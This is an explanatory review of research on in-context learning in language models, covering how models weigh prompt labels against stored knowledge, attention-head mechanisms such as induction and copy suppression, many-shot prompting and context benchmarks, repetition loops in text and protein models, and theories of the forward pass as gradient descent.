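When the labels in the prompt are correct, accuracy doesn't show whether the model is relying on the prompt or on its training, because both lead to the same answer. Flipped labels make the two conflict, so the model can't follow both. Meaningless labels remove the conflict, so they can test whether the model learns which label goes with which kind of review, but not whether it would follow the prompt over its training. The model can still use what it knows about sentiment to sort the reviews, because only the names of the two groups are new.

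Random labels are the easiest to misread. If accuracy stays high, the model did not need correct labels, but it may still have used them. Imagine a predictor that considers two rules, the usual meaning of the labels and the reverse, and expects 90% of examples to follow whichever rule is in force. If $r$ examples have the usual label and $f$ have the reversed one, the odds in favour of the usual meaning are

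$$\text{odds}=\text{prior odds}\times 9^{\,r-f}$$

With eight examples of each kind, the odds do not change. This predictor takes every label into account and still answers "positive".

### Random labels that cost little

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two methods of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels on the prompt's 16 examples with random ones usually lowered performance by 0–5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with only wrong labels still beat prompts with no examples, though they lowered GPT-J's classification performance by nearly 10 points compared with correct labels.

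Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3–16 points in most of the settings tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

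Some of the models tested hardly beat guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their performance much. GPT-3, the largest model, was tested on only six datasets. The results show that few-shot prompts can help without correct labels, but they don't show that models ignore the labels.

### Larger models and flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) created a clearer conflict by flipping an increasing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% on a two-label task meant that the model was following the flipped examples. With all labels flipped, average accuracy for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If the model had reversed all its original answers, accuracy would have been 9.7%. Small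 models' accuracy hardly changed, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override meanings learned in training emerges with scale. The evidence for a size threshold is weaker than this suggests, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of several of the models. They also classed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models, which makes the claim partly circular. The comparison within Google's PaLM family is fairer, since its three models differed only in size.

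Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy more in small models than in large ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6%, but it weakened the models' ability to follow flipped labels. When the labels in the prompt were flipped, ordinary PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while none of the tuned PaLM models fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability, even though the training included no flipped labels.

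### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that examples help in two ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from texts to labels. They measured task recognition by using random labels, and task learning by using numbers, letters or symbols as labels. Models associated even "0" with negative sentiment, so they reassigned these labels to classes for every prompt.

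Across 16 datasets and three model families, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew or prompts included more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model was as accurate with abstract labels as with correct ones.

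The same model fell only to chance accuracy in the flipped-label test. It could learn new names for the classes but could not reliably swap two familiar ones, so failing the flipped-label test does not show that a model cannot learn a mapping.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task learning may be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model links the new symbols to concepts it already has. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training.

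### Labels matter, but old preferences remain

A model's accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities it assigns change. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured both, using every number of examples that fit in the prompt. On the SST-2 film reviews, random labels lowered the log-likelihood that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the correct answers by 0.51 on average, or about 40% less probability. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse.

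The researchers also built a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of them supplied private messages they had written to each other, and the model had to work out from labelled examples which of the two had written a new message. All but one of the models did better than chance. They may have learned in training how writers differ in general, but they could learn how these two wrote only from the prompt.

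With flipped labels, models of all sizes learned the reversed rule to some extent, contrary to the claim that small models ignore it. But their predictions remained less certain than with correct labels. This gap levelled off without closing, and an instruction saying that the labels were flipped helped only at first. With the neutral labels A and B, the models learned either assignment equally well. They learned these labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than flipped ones.

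Kossen and colleagues then changed the rule within the prompt, either giving the model $N$ examples of one rule followed by $N$ of the other, or alternating between the two. Each prompt contained equal evidence for both rules, but the models favoured whichever rule came last. If they had weighted all the examples equally, the order would not have mattered.

### Label tests from 2025 and 2026

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight more recent models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks. After eight SST-2 examples with flipped labels, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time. Its accuracy against the true labels was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% after eight correctly labeled examples. The prompt also told the model to classify sentiment, which conflicted with the flipped labels.

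Krishna Kumar's headline result, that models override the meaning of labels in exactly 0% of cases, is true by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and no answer can match both. The 52.6% figure is more informative and shows a model divided between the prompt and what it learned in training.

Other results also make a simple size threshold unlikely. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested learned flipped tasks, including a 1.3-billion-weight version of Mamba, though attention-based models gained most from additional examples. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models often alternate during training between following flipped labels and memorised patterns, so a comparison of finished models could depend partly on when training stopped. On one set of film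 reviews, however, small models consistently kept to the memorised pattern, while large ones often followed the prompt.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for the trend with size. It compares natural and flipped prompts to separate the part of the logit margin that follows the examples ($R$) from the part that follows the meaning of the words ($P$). From the smallest model to one with 8 billion weights, the ratio $P/R$ fell from 1.03 to 0.73, and the margin in favour of the flipped label rose from −0.03 to 1.05 nats. If that margin is simply $R-P$, then $R$ grew from roughly 1 to 3.9 nats and $P$ from roughly 1 to 2.8, so the larger model had a stronger stored preference, but its response to the examples had grown more.

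Training after the initial phase multiplied both parts by about 2.5, so the larger part stayed larger. In the PaLM models, by contrast, instruction tuning shifted the balance toward stored meanings, so the effect probably depends on the training method.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle with the usual answers reversed, so the model had to answer "No" if a series of steps led back to the start and "Yes" if it didn't. Prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked much better. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) found that flipped labels harmed predictions about short proteins more than missing labels did, which shows that the models used the labels. The harm was relatively modest for datasets published before the models' training ended,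 as one would expect if the models partly remembered those data.

### Heads that favour the stored capital

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested how models respond when a single sentence in the prompt contradicts a stored fact. They paired each country with every other country's capital, producing 62,992 prompts, and asked the model for the country's correct capital. Pythia-1.4B gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the stored capital 43% of the time. It relied on memory more when the country was common in its training data, and was less likely to give the false city when that city was common.

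To find the heads behind each answer, they measured each head's direct contribution to the difference between the two logits:

$$\Delta_h=o_h\cdot(u_{\text{prompt}}-u_{\text{stored}})$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output at the last position, and the two $u$ vectors are the unembedding vectors of the two cities. A head with a negative $\Delta_h$ favours the stored capital. The strongest such "memory head" was head 7 in layer 15. "In-context heads", which favour the city in the prompt, had positive values.

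Yu and colleagues then multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7. If the head had favoured "Warsaw" by 2 logits, it would now favour "London" by 1.4. This change alone made the model give the city in the prompt in 86.2% of cases and the stored capital in 4%. Strengthening the memory head instead raised the share of stored answers only to 50%, perhaps because MLPs hold much of the factual knowledge.

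The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of fact, where it increased invalid answers. The head therefore did not control in general whether the model answered from memory or from context.

### Stored facts that win through suppression

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They included only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, so a lack of knowledge could not explain the results. The model still ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases.

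Several heads in the model's later layers copied "Google". Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, provided about 70% of the total contribution against it. They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by retrieving "Apple". L10H7 is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues analysed. Disabling both heads reduced the share of correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. When these models answer with a stored fact instead of the false word, it is largely because they copy the false word less strongly. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirms this pattern in both models.

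*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers whether such heads suppress falsehoods specifically or copying in general. If they suppress copying in general, they should also lower the logit of a true answer that appears in the prompt. The earlier analysis of L10H7 supports general copy suppression, since that head responds to words the model is about to repeat, whether or not they are true. Heads' roles may also be less stable than these experiments suggest. A later benchmark study by Li and colleagues found that heads can switch between supporting memory and supporting context when the conflict changes slightly.

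### Why size has opposite effects on labels and facts

Larger models follow flipped labels more readily, but they tend to resist false facts. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to give the answer learned in training more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53.

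This correlation arises partly because the small models often had no stored answer. Without a false statement in the prompt, Pythia's accuracy on these facts rose from 13% at 160 million weights to 53% at 12 billion. Larger models are probably also better at using the prompt, as the flipped-label results suggest, but one false sentence is much weaker evidence than 32 consistent examples.

The effect of a country's frequency was less general, appearing clearly in 17 of the 31 models and not at all in the two largest Qwen3 models. The training data of those two may have included even obscure capitals often enough for the models to store them well. Training after the initial phase reduced Qwen3's reliance on memory by 12.7 percentage points on average and increased that of the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models by 20.9 points.

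The prompt's wording could matter more than any of this. In one model, changing only the question shifted the share of answers learned in training by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph often had the opposite effect in other model families. Only a coherent passage elaborating on the false statement made every model follow the prompt more.

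### Interference between successive tasks

Two parts of a prompt can also conflict with each other. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers to predict the output of a function from examples. Each input had two numbers, and the function was either linear or quadratic:

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\frac{w_1x_1^2+w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt3}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ were new in every sequence. Test prompts started with up to 20 linear examples, switched to quadratic ones from an unrelated function, and ended with a quadratic question.

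More linear examples made the quadratic predictions worse. More quadratic examples improved them, but each one helped less than the last. With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the error was almost always zero, so the model had enough information to solve the task, and the earlier linear examples were causing the errors. When there were very few quadratic examples, however, a few linear ones could reduce the error.

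The models recovered fastest if they had trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic functions, and slowest if the two kinds had alternated at random. The first group also became much worse at predicting linear functions, so it may have recovered quickly because it had partly forgotten them.

No training sequence contained a switch, so training gave these models no evidence that early examples could become outdated. Their errors are a reasonable result. Interference also occurs with natural text, even though it contains changes of topic. Rød and colleagues cite an experiment in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, but only about 75% of them when a single prompt held eight stories.

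### Weak use of the prompt or sensible weighing

The odds formula gives a rough standard for judging these results. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning. If it assigns each label a 90% chance of following the rule, four flipped examples bring the odds to about 1 to 6.6, and eight should make the flipped meaning almost certain. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct was still evenly divided after eight, as it would be if it assigned each label only a 70% chance of following the rule. That lower estimate could be sensible, because mislabelled data and mistaken claims are common in text, while texts that swap the meanings of "positive" and "negative" are rare.

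Whether it is good for a model to follow the examples also depends on whether the user meant to redefine the labels or made mistakes. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) treats flipped labels as noise and describes larger models as more easily affected by it.

The gradual shift from memory to context is consistent with a language model weighing one against the other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fitted a model of changing beliefs to a language model's responses to flipped sentiment labels. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the language model's behaviour as the number of examples and the strength of direct changes to the language model's internal state varied. The good fit shows that the shift is regular, but not that the language model gives the examples the right weight.

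Several findings are hard to explain as a sensible weighing of the prompt against what was learned in training. Enough consistent examples should overcome any finite preference for the learned answer, but in the models that Kossen and colleagues tested, the gap in certainty levelled off. A paragraph about plant cells contains no evidence about a capital city, yet it changed which answer the model gave. The effect of rewording is less clear evidence, because a direct question may invite a factual answer where an unfinished sentence invites repetition. The models use information in the prompt, and often give it a defensible weight, but that weight also depends on features of the text that are irrelevant to which answer is right.

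## Copying and learning from the prompt in large models

Nearly all the evidence about mechanism comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Large commercial models can do things that small ones can't, such as translating with a whole grammar book in the prompt, and studying them can show whether circuits found in simplified settings also operate in models people use every day. But only the developer can inspect a closed model's weights or disable its attention heads, and outsiders rarely know what its training data contained. A model that correctly answers questions about a document in its prompt may have seen that document in training.

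A model can also reach a correct answer by using the prompt in different ways. It may repeat text verbatim, imitate worked examples or apply a rule that the prompt states, and each of these needs separate evidence.

### Induction inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, retrieves text verbatim from its prompt. The prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends, one sentence later, with another "Aunt", after which the model predicts "Sally".

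Anthropic's previous method had shown that information moved from "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but it held the attention weights fixed and so could not explain why any head attended to "Sally". For the new study, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Each feature $f$ has a direction $v_f$ and a strength $a_f(i)$ at position $i$. Leaving out scaling and error terms, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

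$$s_{i,j}\approx\sum_f\sum_g a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\;v_fW_{QK}v_g^{\top}$$

The largest terms show which feature of the current token matched which feature of the earlier one. For the Aunt Sally prompt, they show the same steps as in the two-head circuit, but with looser matching and more heads.

| Step | Two-layer models | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the predecessor | A head attends to the previous position | Several heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt", because first names match titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." |
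| Finding the match | The current token matches a recorded predecessor | Heads at the second "Aunt" look for names, especially those of aunts and uncles |
| Copying | The head raises the logit of the token it attends to | Heads carry "Sally" forward, which raises its logit |

This is K-composition again, since the later heads find "Sally" using information that earlier heads wrote at that token. The analysis left out position, so it does not show how the model would choose among several titles before a name.

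To test the matching step, Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where selected heads used it to decide where to attend. The model then stopped predicting "Sally" and fell back on stored statistics, giving generic names for aunts. This is strong evidence that the feature guided the retrieval. The researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that other heads compensated, because altering fewer than half as many was enough when they froze the attention of the rest.

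A longer name shows why a model might combine several kinds of match. When the prompt introduces Aunt Mary Sue and later reaches "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The second "Mary" matches a feature on "Sue" that marks it as the token after "Mary", and the two tokens also match on features for the names of aunts and uncles. Suppose each match adds 4 to the attention score. The first "Mary" might get 4 for being part of an aunt's name, but "Sue" would get 8 and so receive about 55 times as much attention.

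Attention can also transform what it retrieves. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large), which isn't in the prompt. When the researchers inhibited features for "opposite" in the relevant queries, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit". These results all come from individual prompts, so they show that such mechanisms exist in a production model but not how often the model uses them.

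### Loose matching with literal copying

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later studied the same model's attention heads across ordinary text and found induction heads throughout the network. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers also matched opposites, words across languages, and the first items of two lists.

The head they traced in most detail works on rhyme. In one poem, a line ends with "dream" and a later line ends with "gleam", a word that has not occurred before. At "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after that sound. It then raises the logit of a line break, copying the exact token as a literal induction head would, although it matched the two words only by sound.

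This supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that induction in large models extends beyond repeated tokens. However, the finding about exact copying is based on one attention head.

Another head copies without a repeated pattern. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the option that earlier layers have marked as correct and copies that option's letter. Luger and colleagues found the same head copying relevant content in dialogues and sentiment tasks. They think it performs one general function, but aren't fully convinced. A third head clearly has several functions. It connects the two tokens of a year, connects the parts of long words, and compares line breaks.

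### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) set a much harder task in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. Models had to translate between English and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any text online, using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The paper scores translations with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

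Google's *Gemini 1.5* report (2024) repeated the test with all the material in one prompt, including a grammar of about 500 pages. It described the model's translations into Kalamang as similar in quality to those of the human learner. The model is very unlikely to have produced them from statistics learned in training, but the result doesn't show which part of the material it used. It may have imitated the translated sentences, which supply words, endings and word order already assembled, or applied the grammar's stated rules to new words, or both.

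In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split a grammar book into its translated examples and its explanations, and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. When the researchers supplied grammatical information as a compact summary of the language's features, it was more useful for judging whether sentences were grammatical and for labelling the parts of words.

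The Kalamang result is therefore good evidence that models learn from examples but poor evidence that they learn from a grammar. The chrF measure may exaggerate this contrast somewhat because it scores matching letters, and a translation loses only a few matches for a wrong ending but many for an unknown word. The experiments also used models from 2024.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to thousands of worked examples and saw large gains over few-shot prompts on a wide range of tasks. The model also largely overcame the usual meanings of sentiment labels. When the labels were flipped, its accuracy was low with few examples but approached its accuracy with normal labels as the number of examples grew.

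The model might be inferring a rule from the whole set of examples, or a larger set might just be more likely to include one that resembles the new case. If each example has a 1% chance of being a close match, a set of 10 will include at least one about 10% of the time, and a set of 300 about 95% of the time.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found evidence for the simpler explanation, that the model retrieves the labels of similar examples. They let each example attend only to nearby examples, while the test question could still attend to all of them. Accuracy on classification tasks stayed close to its normal level, so the model gained little from relating distant examples to one another. This kind of retrieval resembles induction with loose matching, though the experiment did not identify the heads involved.

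Tasks that require all the examples in the prompt are harder than tasks where the most similar examples are enough. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) compared the two in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*. Leading models performed well on the similarity tasks with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models were already significantly worse at 16,000 tokens on tasks that required all the examples. More examples improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning.

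Agarwal and colleagues found that a long list of problems without solutions could also improve performance on reasoning tasks. The model had no answers to copy, so imitation cannot explain every gain from long prompts. The problems probably helped the model identify the kind of task.

### Stated rules in unfamiliar material

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use new knowledge from a prompt. Experts wrote 500 contexts by inventing material, altering real material or using obscure and recent sources, and based 1,899 tasks on them. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so stored knowledge was not enough.

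The table gives the share of tasks solved by the best model, GPT-5.1, and by the ten models on average.

| Material | All ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Systems of rules | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedures | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Data and simulations | 11.7% | 18.1% |
| All tasks | 17.2% | 23.7% |

These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets them all. If a model met each criterion independently with probability $p$, it would solve about $p^{16.6}$ of the tasks. For GPT-5.1's score of 23.7%, $p$ would be about 0.92. This is only a rough guide because real errors tend to occur together, but a model can use most of the material correctly and still solve few tasks. Some criteria concern format, and between 33% and 46% of each model's failed answers contained a format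 error. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Dou and colleagues sorted the other errors into ignoring the context and misusing it. Stronger models ignored it less often, but every model misused it in 60–66% of its failed answers. At least among these models, finding the relevant passage seems to improve with general ability more than applying it does.

In one case, a user asked for a program to send a drone on an urgent delivery and demanded a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, because it was not in the documentation, but its program left out a compulsory request for airspace clearance, as well as the drone's number and destination. The model only had to look for the function's name to reject it. The clearance rule was harder to apply because the user had not mentioned it, so the model had to recognise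 that it was relevant without a matching phrase in the request.

Legal tasks show a similar contrast. Every model solved more than 29% of tasks that involved finding and applying explicit provisions. The models did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and principles.

Dou and colleagues also conclude that inferring laws from data is harder than applying stated rules, but their more detailed scores make this less clear. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall average. Its low score for the whole category comes from the tasks based on observational data and simulations, and acting in a simulation does not necessarily test the ability to infer laws.

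*CL-bench* mostly tests stated rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their sources and found that 71.6% came from explicit statements and 2.0% from implicit examples. Twelve methods intended to help models use their context brought only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

Models do no better on less orderly material, such as the group chats, personal archives and records of everyday behaviour in *CL-bench Life* (2026). The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks, and the average was 13.8%.

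### Repetition loops

Copying can also make output worse. A model that generates text adds each predicted token to its context, so repeating a phrase once makes the model more likely to repeat it again. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition, and that a model can get stuck in a loop if it always chooses likely continuations.

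The toy induction head from the A B C A example behaves the same way. It gives each match a score of 5 and has a copying strength of 10. In a 500-token text with a vocabulary of 1,000, ignoring stray attention, the probability of the copied token depends on the number of earlier matches as follows.

| Earlier matches | Attention on matches | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1% |
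| 2 | 37% | 4% |
| 5 | 60% | 29% |
| 10 | 75% | 65% |

Each copy adds another match, which makes the next copy more likely. A trained model may counteract this with heads that suppress copying, or with evidence from elsewhere in the text that the phrase should end.

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in LLMs* (2025) attributes real loops to this mechanism. It reports that induction heads come to dominate the logits during repetition and leave other heads with little influence. This is good evidence that induction heads sustain loops, but weaker evidence that they start them, because they need an earlier copy of the text to repeat.

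### Repeated motifs in proteins and RNA

The same tendency affects language models trained on biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, so a model can treat each amino acid as a token. Researchers use the probability such a model gives to a sequence to estimate whether the protein would work. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, found that many of the natural sequences with the highest probabilities contained repeated motifs.

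They tested the effect by joining a sequence to a copy of itself. Their main model, ESM2, predicts a hidden residue from the residues on both sides. Its perplexity on doubled sequences fell to about 1, the lowest possible value, even when the original was a random string of residues. The perplexity of ProGen2, which reads in one direction, also fell sharply but not as far. This is expected, because a one-way model has no copy to use during the first half. If its perplexity on a random string is 20 in the first half and 1 in the second, its overall perplexity is $\sqrt{20\times1}\approx4.5$.

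Masking tests showed that ESM2 could predict a hidden residue by copying the corresponding one from a repeat of the same protein segment. When the researchers hid a tryptophan in a single segment, the model gave several similar residues as plausible predictions. When they added a second copy of the segment, it confidently predicted tryptophan. Hiding the corresponding residue in the second copy made the prediction uncertain again, while hiding a different one did not. When they replaced the corresponding tryptophan with lysine, a poor fit for that position, the model confidently predicted lysine for the hidden residue.

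The pattern held across thousands of protein segments, which shows that the model retrieves the residue from the other copy. Stored statistics still had some influence. In natural proteins, the model was less likely to copy tryptophan and cysteine, the two rarest residues, but this difference disappeared in random sequences.

Kantroo and colleagues compare the process to induction heads but did not trace a circuit. One of their experiments suggests a more elaborate mechanism. They made pairs of random sequences that agreed only at every other position, so no two adjacent positions both matched. A rule based on the preceding residue would find many false matches, since each residue occurs about five times in a random string of 100. ESM2 still favoured the residue at the corresponding position, as if it had aligned the two sequences as a whole.

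The type of model also matters. A Mamba-based model's predictions remained uncertain even after 32 repetitions of a unit of five to nine residues. A nine-residue unit contains fewer than 40 bits of information, so limited memory is an unlikely explanation.

RNA models can retrieve a transformed copy as well as an exact one. Many RNA molecules fold into hairpins, where one stretch pairs with a second stretch that is its reverse, with each base replaced by its pairing partner. An RNA model with 650 million weights predicted a random sequence with near certainty when the prompt contained this reversed, base-swapped version of it. The model could not use a version that was only reversed or only base-swapped, neither of which has a biological role. It seems to have learned the complete transformation because it is common in RNA, without learning the two steps separately.

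In protein design, this effect can make a meaningless repetitive sequence look highly viable. It also hides information about real proteins with repeated parts, because the model's predictions reflect what the other copy contains rather than which mutations the protein could tolerate. Based on the masking tests, hiding the corresponding residue in every copy at once may partly solve the problem. This would be harder for imperfect repeats because researchers would first have to align the copies, and ESM2 could still retrieve information from a repeat when half of the positions differed.

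## Theories of the forward pass as a learning algorithm

Hundreds of worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers much as extra training data would, although the weights stay fixed. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the forward pass itself carries out a learning procedure. In one account, it performs gradient descent, the method developers use to train models. In another, the context acts as a temporary change to the MLP weights. In a third, prediction is Bayesian inference about which task the prompt contains.

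### A gradient step in one attention layer

Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose a prompt holds $N$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ and a numerical label $y_i$, and a linear model predicts the label as $Wx$. The squared-error loss and one step with learning rate $\eta$ are

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2,\qquad W_{\text{new}}=W-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

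If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input $x_q$ after one step is

$$W_{\text{new}}x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one attention layer can compute this if it has no softmax. The query is $x_q$, the keys are the inputs $x_i$ and the values are the labels $y_i$. The dot products serve directly as attention weights, and the output matrix multiplies the sum by $\eta/N$. The layer never computes $W$ itself, only the prediction that the updated $W$ would give.

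A prompt might give two examples of the rule $y=2x$, with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4, followed by the new input 3. With a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient step moves $W$ from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. The attention layer computes the dot product of each example input with the new input, which gives 3 and 6, and returns 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3.

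To allow further steps, the layer also subtracts the new prediction for each example from that example's label, so the labels 2 and 4 become the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. This matches a second gradient step, which moves $W$ to 1.5. With more layers, the prediction approaches the correct answer, 6.

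### Transformers trained on regression

A transformer needs particular weights to implement gradient descent in its forward pass, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training might not produce them. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether it does by training a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and inputs of ten numbers. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched those constructed to implement gradient descent. When the inputs were larger than any in training, its errors grew just as those of gradient descent did. The matching weights and errors are better evidence that the layer learned gradient descent than matching accuracy would be, because two methods can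 be equally accurate for different reasons.

Models with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these models also transformed the inputs at each layer in a way that speeds up gradient descent, which is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The transformation changes the variation $\lambda$ in each direction to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, where $\gamma$ is a constant learned in training. With $\gamma=0.1$, values of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5.

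Two other studies from 2022 used similar tasks. Garg and colleagues trained transformers on prompts of input–output pairs from simple functions, and Akyürek and colleagues constructed a chain of layers that performs one gradient step. Both found that trained transformers predicted about as well as models fitted by gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that Akyürek and colleagues saw this behaviour only in small models, and that larger ones behaved more like ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting line directly. In the two-point example, least squares predicts 6 immediately, whereas two gradient steps reach only 4.5. The two methods are harder to tell apart in deep models, because many gradient steps reach the same answer as least squares.

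### Objections from pretrained language models

All these transformers were trained on regression problems, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues argue that the regression studies show what a transformer can do with suitable weights, but not that language models acquire such weights.

One of their objections is that the construction needs query and key matrices in which over 99.99% of entries are zero, while those in the language model LLaMA-7B have far fewer values near zero. This objection is fairly weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and many pairs of dense matrices have a sparse product.

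The order of the examples is a more serious problem. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order cannot affect it. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. They also fine-tuned the model on the same articles, using variants of gradient descent that can depend on order, and its outputs varied much less than when it was prompted. To take several steps over the whole set, the construction also requires every example to receive information from all the others, but in a language model an example cannot attend to later ones.

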